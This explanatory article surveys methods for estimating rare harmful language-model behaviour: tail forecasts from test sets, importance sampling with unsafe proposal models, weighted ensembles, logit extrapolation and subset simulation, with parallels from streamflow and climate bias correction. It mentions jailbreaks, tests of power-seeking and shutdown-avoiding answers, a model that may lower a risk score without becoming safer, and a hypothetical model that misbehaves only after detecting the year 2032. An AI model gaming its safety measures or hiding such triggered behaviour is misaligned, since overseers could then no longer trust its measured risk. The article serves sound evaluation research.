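Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no query exceeds a threshold of 10%, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply, is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high although no single query had a high elicitation probability.

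Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, not the rate of harmful replies. If the threshold is 10%, a query that produces a harmful reply 9% of the time doesn't count towards it. Aggregate risk is closer to the rate, but it stops being informative in a large deployment because it is above 99% once the expected number of events reaches five. The expected number, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities, remains useful.

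For the worked example, the forecasts depend on the value at the top 0.1% as follows:

| Forecast | Value of 0.001 | Value of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk at one query in a million | 0.054 | 0.014 |
| Queries with an elicitation probability above 0.1 | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Expected harmful replies from the riskiest 1% of queries, in a deployment of 10 million | 55 | 28 |

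Halving one measured probability changes the expected number of harmful replies by a factor of two, the worst-query risk by four and the behaviour frequency by 250. The expected number changes least because it depends mostly on queries that are only moderately rare. With the higher probability, about 43 of the 55 replies come from queries no rarer than one in 10,000, and about one comes from queries rarer than one in a million. A developer estimating the expected number of harmful replies may therefore need less extrapolation than one who worries about a single very effective jailbreak, which an attacker could repeat or share. This assumes the tail has the same shape as in the example, and would not hold for a model whose harmful replies all come from one query in a million.

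### How close the forecasts came

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries on each, all designed to draw out dangerous information. They then split these queries into small test sets and larger simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, to compare each forecast with the actual results in deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

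For comparison, they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the worst case from the curve's tail. Average queries therefore determine its forecast of extreme ones. The errors below are average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of 10, and 2 means a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
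|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The straight line is clearly better than the baseline, but an error of 1.7 still means that forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of those errors probably involve very small probabilities, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts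 were within a factor of ten.

Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the straight line's error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal baseline. This is probably because the ten highest of 1,000 scores are extreme, whereas the ten highest of 100 are only the top tenth.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The straight-line estimate was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal estimate in 72%. The baseline does so badly on behaviour frequency because a moderate underestimate of the scores becomes a very large underestimate of how common dangerous queries are, as the sensitivity in the worked example would suggest.

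The experiments on misaligned answers used multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. The queries were 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from the business that deploys the model), and the elicitation probability was the chance of choosing the misaligned option. The average error was 0.06, but this includes questions on which some tested system prompt had already produced the misaligned answer. On questions where none had, which is where a forecast is needed, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. They also caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

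A model can give away dangerous information in many ways besides a fixed sentence, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 to 500 for each of 10,000 queries, and checked them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten. When the worst query's probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four. This is the most encouraging result in the paper because it comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it took more than a million sampled replies.

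All of these models date from 2024. The deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, and the queries in both came from the same distribution, in most cases from the same automated query writer. The step from 10,000 tests to 10 million interactions in the running example is already at the limit of what Jones and colleagues studied. They correctly argue that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a small error in the slope or shape grows with every further power of ten.

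### Bent tails and missing kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the worst-query forecast into parts with different causes. One part is noise from fitting a line to only a few scores, which would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. With ten scores, this noise also biases the forecast upwards. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, the highest score in a test set tends to be rarer than its assigned share of $1/(m+1)$ implies, so the fitted line rises too quickly. This may partly explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.

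Another part of the error comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if the scores grow more slowly than the fitted line as queries get rarer, and too low if they grow faster. Fitting more than ten scores reduces the noise but can increase the error from curvature, because the line then covers a longer stretch of the tail. When Schwarzer and Niekum used the length of the reply as the score, the average error passed through zero at around 80 scores. When the score was the average improbability of the reply's words, the error was about six times as large with 500 scores as with ten.

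They also tested the method on real user prompts labelled as toxic in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and defined the elicitation probability as the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for every model was too low at some deployment size. At the worst size for each model, the actual worst case was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

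This test is harsh because ten out of 44 prompts is nearly a quarter of the set, which is hardly a tail, and because it uses the worst deployment size for each model. With 5,000 test prompts and deployments of 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum tried on WildChat, probably because several of these scores have an upper limit that a straight line can exceed. For a score based on offensive first words, the average error was well below zero with 1,000 test prompts and well above zero with 25,000, although the deployment was ten times larger than the test set both times. Developers who correct for low forecasts at one scale could easily make their forecasts worse by applying the same correction at another.

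The most serious problem arises when the test set lacks a whole kind of query. Suppose that a certain style of attack makes up a share $\epsilon$ of all queries and is far more effective than anything else. The chance that it is absent from $m$ tests but present among $N$ deployed queries is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right]$$

If $\epsilon$, the fraction of queries that are attacks of the rare kind, is one in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests include none of them, while a deployment of 10 million queries would contain around 100. When the tests include none, the line fitted to their results describes only the other queries. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on the rare kind, no forecaster who sees only common queries can do better.

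Extrapolating from the worst tested queries can fail even when the test prompts closely resemble real traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference (KL divergence and Wasserstein distance) yet have an arbitrarily large gap between their worst cases once the deployment is large enough. In their construction, the distributions differ only in a component that supplies about two queries in the entire deployment. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies varied substantially between artificial prompt distributions, so a tail estimate for a model means little unless the reader knows which prompts produced it.

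Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. Their main language experiment was a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so test sets usually contained none, while deployment sets usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

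Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts produced models whose replies were mostly asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept replies normal and reduced the error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs a deployment-scale set of prompts that includes examples of the rare kind, so it doesn't help with attacks nobody has thought of. They acknowledge that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

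### Forecasts for reworded queries

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the original method's reliance on a handwritten target sentence. It estimates the probability of any harmful reply to a query by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. It then examines how well these estimates predict the risk of queries outside the test set.

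Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. In 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests, but to 61% when each was replaced by its worst paraphrase. A test set with one wording per request can therefore miss much of the tail, even if it covers every topic that users will ask about.

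For the forecast, they pooled all 7,725 paraphrases and put a random 30% into a test set and the other 70% into a simulated deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

When 1% of tested queries exceed $\tau$, for instance, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues found this approximation reliable for the deployment queries at various thresholds, though they show the agreement in a plot and give no error figure.

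The result is limited because Angell and colleagues took $F$ directly from the tested queries without fitting a tail to it. If no tested query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau) = 1$ and the forecast is zero, however many queries the deployment contains. The formula can estimate how often known levels of risk will recur, but it can't predict a query worse than the worst one tested. The deployment set was also only a little over twice the size of the test set.

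The random split also put paraphrases of the same request on both sides. For any given request, the chance that all 25 paraphrases landed in the deployment set is about 1 in 7,500, so the test set almost certainly included some version of every request, and the deployment set only added new wordings. Keeping all the paraphrases of a request on the same side would have better tested whether the forecast carries over to requests that weren't in the evaluation.

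Better estimates for individual queries could improve the straight-line method, as Angell and colleagues suggest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same for a different estimator. Either estimator would replace the probability of a fixed sentence with something closer to the probability of harm, but the forecast would still depend on the ten riskiest queries in the test set and on whether the dangerous kinds of query are among them.

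## Sampling methods that make rare behaviours more frequent

If a model gives a harmful reply to some query once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 10,000 replies will see only about one. Physicists and engineers have long had methods that need fewer samples to estimate the probability of rare events. They sample from a process in which the event is common, or steer the samples towards it in stages, and then correct the result to give the probability under the original process.

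Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought this problem to language models as "low probability estimation". The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by random sampling. They used very small models that always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so all the randomness came from the inputs. The property was that the model produced a particular token. Much of the later work instead fixes the query and estimates how often the model's varying replies are harmful.

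### Reweighting replies from another model

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $x$ to a certain query, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability of the query is then

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x)$$

Now take a second distribution $Q$, the *proposal*, which can produce every harmful reply that $P$ can. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ changes nothing:

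$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

But the right-hand side is now an average over replies drawn from $Q$. *Importance sampling* estimates it by drawing $k$ replies from the proposal and giving each harmful one the weight $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i)$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions approaches $p$. Computing the weights requires the probability of each whole reply under both models, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

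Suppose that $p$ is 0.0001, that a proposal gives harmful replies with probability 0.2, and that all the harmful replies have the same weight. The weight must be 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Out of 500 replies from the proposal, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate will be around 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. The only uncertainty is in the count of harmful replies, which gives a relative standard error of

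$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.2}{500\times 0.2}} \approx 9\%$$

To get the same precision by sampling from the model directly, one would need about 1.25 million replies.

Real proposals save much less because the weights vary. If $q$ is the probability of harm under the proposal and $c$ is the standard deviation of the harmful replies' weights divided by their mean, the relative standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1+c^2}{q}-1\right)}$$

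With $c = 3$, the error in the example rises from 9% to 31%, because a few heavily weighted replies dominate the sum. The ideal proposal would be the original model restricted to its harmful replies. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single sample would be enough to estimate $p$. Testers usually can't sample from that distribution, so they look for a proposal close to it.

### Harmful replies that the proposal misses

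A more serious problem, which the equal weights hid, arises when the proposal almost never produces some of the original model's harmful replies. Suppose half of the harmful probability, 0.00005, comes from replies that the proposal produces only once in a billion samples. For example, the proposal might comply openly with dangerous requests but almost never reveal the same information in the middle of a story, as the original model sometimes does. The proposal still gives harmful replies 20% of the time, but these now represent only the other half of the harmful probability. Each has a weight of 0.00025, so 500 samples give an estimate of about 0.00005. This is half the true value, but the standard error calculated from the samples is still 9%, and nothing else in the data reveals the mistake.

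This estimator is still unbiased. A missed reply would have a weight of 50,000, so a single one among the 500 samples would push the estimate to 100, an impossible value for a probability. That happens about once in two million repetitions, which is just often enough to make the average right. Unbiasedness therefore doesn't help a tester who runs the procedure once, because that run will almost certainly contain none of these replies and the estimate will leave them out.

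If the original model is mixed into the proposal and supplies a tenth of the replies, no weight can exceed 10, but the missed half of the harmful replies would still appear only about once in 200,000 samples. A tester can look for missing kinds of harm by trying several different proposals, but agreement between them is weak evidence that nothing is missing if they were all made by removing safeguards in the same way.

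Wu and Hilton's benchmark contains an extreme version of this failure. The models had one, two or four layers, the target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. For comparison, Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, which would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times. Importance sampling, here a search for inputs that produce the target token, did best overall. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest tokens the search often found no such input, so the estimate was exactly zero.

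An alternative method in the same benchmark uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so $n$ inputs yield $n^2$ artificial cases. This avoids estimates of zero, but it treats the parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

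Whether that makes it worse depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat q$ of a true probability $q$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1$$

Under this rule, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* offers a loss that has adjustable asymmetry and stays finite at zero. When underestimates were penalised heavily, the overestimating method scored better than the paper's newer, less biased method. When the penalties were roughly symmetric, the newer method usually scored better. A developer checking for catastrophic harm would probably want the heavy penalty for underestimates, as long as false alarms do little harm.

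### Harm probabilities for single queries

Angell and colleagues' estimates, which the previous section used for forecasting, come from importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of each model as the proposal. They first sampled directly, putting 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks, to five openly available safety-trained models and drawing 10,000 replies to each query. A separate model judged the replies. The table compares those samples with a single "greedy" reply, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

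| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed.

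I would not read the right-hand column as a clean measure of hidden danger, though.

If 10,000 replies are sampled per query, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of perfectly safe queries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and importance sampling does not remove these mistakes.

The researchers used 10% of the queries to choose one importance sampling proposal per model. A more unsafe proposal produces more harmful replies, but it also differs more from the original model, which makes the weights more variable. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also did at least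 as well as direct sampling in a smaller test on flattery and invented facts, with 20 leading questions for each. Its advantage in that test was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The evidence is weaker at that level than for more common harms, because they checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which would contain on average about one harmful reply. More than a third of the time they would contain none, and the comparison left out queries with no harmful direct samples. Estimates far below one in 10,000 have no direct check.

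Some estimates are that low, including some behind the paraphrase results in the previous section. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 0.15% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern for Phi-4, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

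The probability in all these results is for the model's replies to one exact wording. Knowing it to within 9% is of limited use if the next user's wording can change it a thousandfold. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn queries to models that do not reason before answering. In longer conversations, the importance weights multiply from turn to turn, and testers would need a simulated user who reacts like real users.

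### Copying the promising partial replies

A tester can also sample without the unsafe proposal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every token from the original model but pause at intervals to reallocate the samples. They group the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to end in the rare event, then copy replies in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.

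Suppose a tester has 100 unfinished replies with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look dangerous. The tester continues 50 copies from those two and 50 from the rest. The two replies had a combined weight of 0.02, so each of their 50 copies gets a weight of 0.0004. If ten of these copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated probability of harm is 0.004.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however one groups the replies, though bad grouping makes it noisier. They use the model's internal activations to spot beginnings likely to lead to harmful replies, so this method needs access to the model's internals too. It will help little if a harmful reply looks like any other until its last sentence. Testers can reuse the same samples if they later change the definition of harm, which is an advantage over importance sampling, where a proposal tuned to the old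 definition may rarely produce the new kind of harm. The estimate still applies only to replies to one fixed prompt.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Logit path extrapolation also starts from a model and a less safe variant of it, but uses the models in between. *Logits* are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, one can sample from the blend

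$$\text{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha\,\text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model is the unsafe variant, which complies with most harmful requests, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original model. In experiments on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rose, once compliance was below 50%. A tester can therefore measure the rate at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common enough to observe, fit a line to its logarithm and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$.

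For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, the line predicts that the rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, reaching one in 100,000 at $\alpha = 1$. If the slope beyond the last measurement is 10% shallower, the true rate is twice as high. The straight line was observed in one model and its variant, and no theory guarantees that it holds elsewhere.

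The experiments used harmful prompts that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these prompts would get at least one compliant reply in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. But the score measured only how well each method ranked the prompts, so it would have been the same if every estimate had been 100 times too high. The importance sampling in the comparison also used the unsafe variant as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

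The estimate can also be wrong because the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the original model insults users with sarcasm once in 100,000 replies and with swear words once in a million, while the unsafe variant swears constantly and is never sarcastic. Blending in more of the variant makes swearing more common but not sarcasm. The line through the measured rates then gives an estimate of about one in a million, when the true rate of insults is 11 in a million. Importance sampling can miss failures in the same way, but here more samples would not fix the problem even in principle, because they would only make the line fit the rate of swearing more precisely. The estimate again applies to replies to a fixed prompt.

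### Multiplying the probabilities of smaller steps

*Subset simulation* reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with the target event $F_m$ at the end. Then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Five successive steps with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of one in 100,000. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) recommends step probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3, because steps with lower probabilities are themselves rare events and higher probabilities require too many steps. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that an event with a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples with this method, at 20,000 per step, compared with 10 million by direct sampling.

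RARETRAP, the method behind Eshra and colleagues' results on extremely long and repetitive replies, applies this to prompts. Each prompt begins as 200 random numbers, which a fixed rule turns into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The procedure starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It then makes small random changes to their numbers and accepts a change only if the new reply is still above the length threshold. This gives 1,000 prompts whose replies all exceed the threshold, and the next round keeps the top 100.

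For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About 33.5% of the prompts in the last set led to replies of at least 20,000 tokens, the target, so the estimate was

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335$$

This took 3,700 replies. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 replies to match it. The real error is larger because each new prompt descends from one of the 100 survivors. The procedure will probably never find a small, isolated group of prompts that causes very long replies if none of those prompts or their neighbours is among the first survivors.

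Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four settings. In each setting, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct estimate. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The method needs only prompts and replies, so outside testers could use it on a commercial model. However, the behaviour must come in degrees, as length does. This makes the method difficult to apply to falsifying a data label, because it is hard to say what would count as nearly doing so.

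The probability refers to the artificial prompts and depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated chance of an overlong reply was 54.5% with prompts built from the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so few of them can have resembled ordinary requests. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts. With the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, for instance, the chance of an overlong reply among the ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

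Wang and colleagues come closer to a deployment by assuming that a fraction $\eta$ of users are attackers and estimating the chance of a safety violation per turn. Their severity score measures how close a conversation lies to known jailbreaks in the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens conversations for unsafe content. Since a high score is not the same as a violation, they correct the result with labelled examples:

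$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{high score}) \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. If one turn in 1,000 scores high, precision is 60% and recall is 80%, then the corrected probability of a violation per turn is 0.75 in 1,000.

The average error was 2.6% when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. For a second style of attack, the average error was 2.9%, but only after Wang and colleagues refitted the correction on examples of that attack. The tester also has to supply $\eta$, the share of users who are attackers. If only attackers cause violations, doubling $\eta$ doubles the estimate, and sampling cannot reveal what $\eta$ will be after release.

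### The inputs behind each estimate

These methods produce probabilities that look alike but refer to different things:

| Method | What the probability refers to |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | Replies to one fixed query |
| Weighted ensemble | Replies to one fixed query |
| Logit path extrapolation | Replies to one fixed query |
| Wu and Hilton's benchmark | Inputs from a formally specified distribution, with the most probable token as output |
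| RARETRAP | Artificial prompts built from a surrogate model's vocabulary |
| SCARCE | Turns from a user population with an assumed share of attackers |

In the earlier sum $r = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$, the methods for fixed queries improve the estimate of $p(x)$, and the others improve the estimate of $r$ for a chosen $D$. Both reduce sampling error, which helps when direct sampling would find no instances of the behaviour. Both still rely on the same assumption about future inputs.

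Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million deployed interactions contain a certain query, and importance sampling gives an estimated elicitation probability of 0.0001 for it, give or take 9%. The forecast is then one harmful reply. If a tenth of those users instead choose a wording with a 10% chance of a harmful reply, there will be about 100 more such replies.

The gap can be much wider if the failure depends on something that testers rarely include. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one test input in a million looks as if it came from that year, a good estimator would correctly give a failure rate of about one in a million, even though every input would look like that in 2032.

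## Using a calibration outside the period in which it was fitted

A developer usually wants to know how often a model will behave harmfully on users' inputs, but better sampling improves the estimate only for inputs that testers have chosen. To estimate the rate in real use, the developer can use earlier models to fit a mapping from test results (the proxy) to rates of harmful behaviour in real use (the target). The developer then applies this mapping to a new model, for which only the proxy exists.

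The mapping can fail because the relation between proxy and target changes after the overlap period. It can also fail in the tail even when nothing changes. Hydrologists and climate scientists have dealt with these failures for decades, using much longer records than AI developers have.

### Extending a short river record

An engineer planning a reservoir may have ten years of flow measurements at the site and sixty years from a gauge on a nearby river. Hirsch (1982), in *A Comparison of Four Streamflow Record Extension Techniques*, examined ways of using the nearby gauge to fill in the missing fifty years. One of them was ordinary linear regression. If $x$ is the flow at the long-running gauge and $y$ is the flow at the site, the estimate for a missing value is

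$$\hat y = \bar y + r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(x - \bar x)$$

The means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$ and the correlation $r$ all come from the years of overlap.

The factor $r$ pulls every estimate towards the mean. This is sensible for a single day, because an extreme flow on one river is partly due to local rain that the other river did not get. But over a whole record the estimates vary too little, because their standard deviation is only $r$ times that of the real flows.

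Suppose that the flows follow a bell curve, that the correlation is 0.8, and that the overlap is long enough to measure everything exactly. A level that the river exceeds 1% of the time lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The estimates vary only 0.8 times as much, so for them the same level lies 2.33/0.8 = 2.91 standard deviations above the mean, and they exceed it 0.18% of the time. The error grows quickly further out:

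| True share of time above the level | Share in the estimates, correlation 0.9 | Share in the estimates, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.49% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 0.030% | 0.006% |

A developer could easily underestimate the number of serious conversations by counting how many have a high predicted severity. Suppose experts have rated the severity of some conversations, a classifier's scores correlate with their ratings at 0.8, and the developer uses regression to predict the ratings for 10 million new conversations. If 0.1% of the new conversations are truly above the level that the experts call serious, there are 10,000 of them, but only about 560 of the predictions will be above that level. The average prediction would still equal the average true rating, so checking the average would not reveal the problem.

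Short overlaps make the estimates worse. By Hirsch's formula, an extended record with 10 overlapping values, 50 missing ones and a correlation of 0.5 has on average only 46% of the true variance. Hirsch was interested in droughts, so he also used simulations to study the lowest flows. The second-lowest of the 60 values should have averaged 1.94 standard deviations below the mean, but with regression it averaged only 1.26.

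### Keeping the variance

The simplest remedy is to leave out $r$:

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(x - \bar x)$$

Hirsch called this MOVE.1, for "maintenance of variance extension". Its estimates vary as much as the real flows did during the overlap. If both rivers' flows follow bell curves, the estimates also exceed any given level as often as the real flows do.

MOVE.1 has a larger error than regression for individual days. Divided by the true variance, the average squared error is $1-r^2$ for regression and $2(1-r)$ for MOVE.1. At a correlation of 0.8, the errors are 0.36 and 0.40, a small difference. At 0.5, they are 0.75 and 1, so MOVE.1 is no better than guessing the mean every day. Moog, Whiting and Thomas (1999), in *Streamflow record extension using power transformations and application to sediment transport*, similarly explain that regression aims to best estimate each day's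 flow, not the whole population of flows.

MOVE.1 can also look much better than it is, because it copies the spread from the overlap period and so gives the right spread even if the correlation is zero. At a correlation of 0.8, the river was really above the 1% level on only about 40% of the days that MOVE.1 puts above it. These errors don't matter for a count of such days if the river behaves as it did during the overlap, but the count will be wrong if the site's flows become more variable and the nearby gauge's do not.

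With short overlaps, MOVE.1 makes the variance slightly too large, by 18% on average in the case above with 10 overlapping values. A refined version, MOVE.2, also uses the rest of the long record to estimate the means and variances. This removes nearly all of the bias, and MOVE.2 had the smallest errors for variance and extremes in Hirsch's simulations. Another option is to add random noise to the regression estimates. Hirsch disliked this because two analysts with the same data would get different records.

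Olson and Meyerhofer (2019), in *Development and Evaluation of a Record Extension Technique for Estimating Discharge*, tested MOVE.1 at six discontinued gauges in New Hampshire, on dates for which measured flows were available. Correlations with the nearby gauges were high, between 0.86 and 0.97 on a logarithmic scale. The estimates accounted for more than 85% of the variance in daily flow at four of the six gauges, and for 45% to 60% at the other two. Even at the four better gauges, it is only certain that more than 35% of the daily estimates were within 15% of the measured flow.

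### Quantile mapping

Climate scientists have a related problem when a model produces too little heavy rain for a valley and they want to correct its projections for the end of the century. They can't pair simulated and observed days, because a simulated 3 May 1985 is not meant to match the real one. *Quantile mapping* instead pairs the distributions of simulated and observed rainfall. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data lies, so 99% of days have less rain than the 99% quantile.

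The first step is to collect simulated and observed daily rainfall for a calibration period, typically thirty years, and sort each set by size. To correct a simulated value from another period, one finds its rank among the simulated values of the calibration period and reads off the observed value with the same rank. In the notation of Aedo-Quililongo, Chadwick and colleagues (2026), in *climQMBC*, a software package for such corrections, this is

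$$\tilde x = F_{o,h}^{-1}\big(F_{m,h}(x)\big)$$

where $F_{m,h}$ gives the share of simulated values below $x$ in the historical calibration period and $F_{o,h}^{-1}$ turns that share back into an observed value. If 30 mm was the 99% quantile in the simulation and 40 mm was the 99% quantile in the observations, a simulated 30 mm becomes 40 mm in any year.

Using a correction outside the period in which it was fitted assumes stationarity, meaning that the same correction holds in any year. Switanek, Troch and colleagues (2017), in *Scaled distribution mapping*, tested this assumption by correcting a climate model's simulated days from 2071–2100 twice, first with a calibration from 1951–1980 and then with one from 1976–2005. If the correction were stable, the two results would be nearly the same. In some places they differed by almost as much as the average change that the model projected for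 the century.

Sampling noise would be a problem even in a stable climate. Switanek and colleagues drew two sets of 200 values from the same distribution, labelling one "observations" and the other "model". The largest value was 32.8 in the observations and 57.3 in the model, so quantile mapping would subtract 24.5 from the model's largest value although the model had no bias. Fitting a smooth curve to each set first reduced this spurious correction to 12.0. Holthuijzen, Beckage and colleagues (2022), in *Robust bias-correction of precipitation extremes using a novel hybrid empirical quantile-mapping method*, describe the same weakness as overfitting. The mapping corrects the calibration data almost perfectly, including their random variation, and may not work on other data.

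A simulated value larger than any in the calibration period also has no rank, so the software needs a separate rule for it, such as reusing the correction for the largest known value or extending the curve in a straight line.

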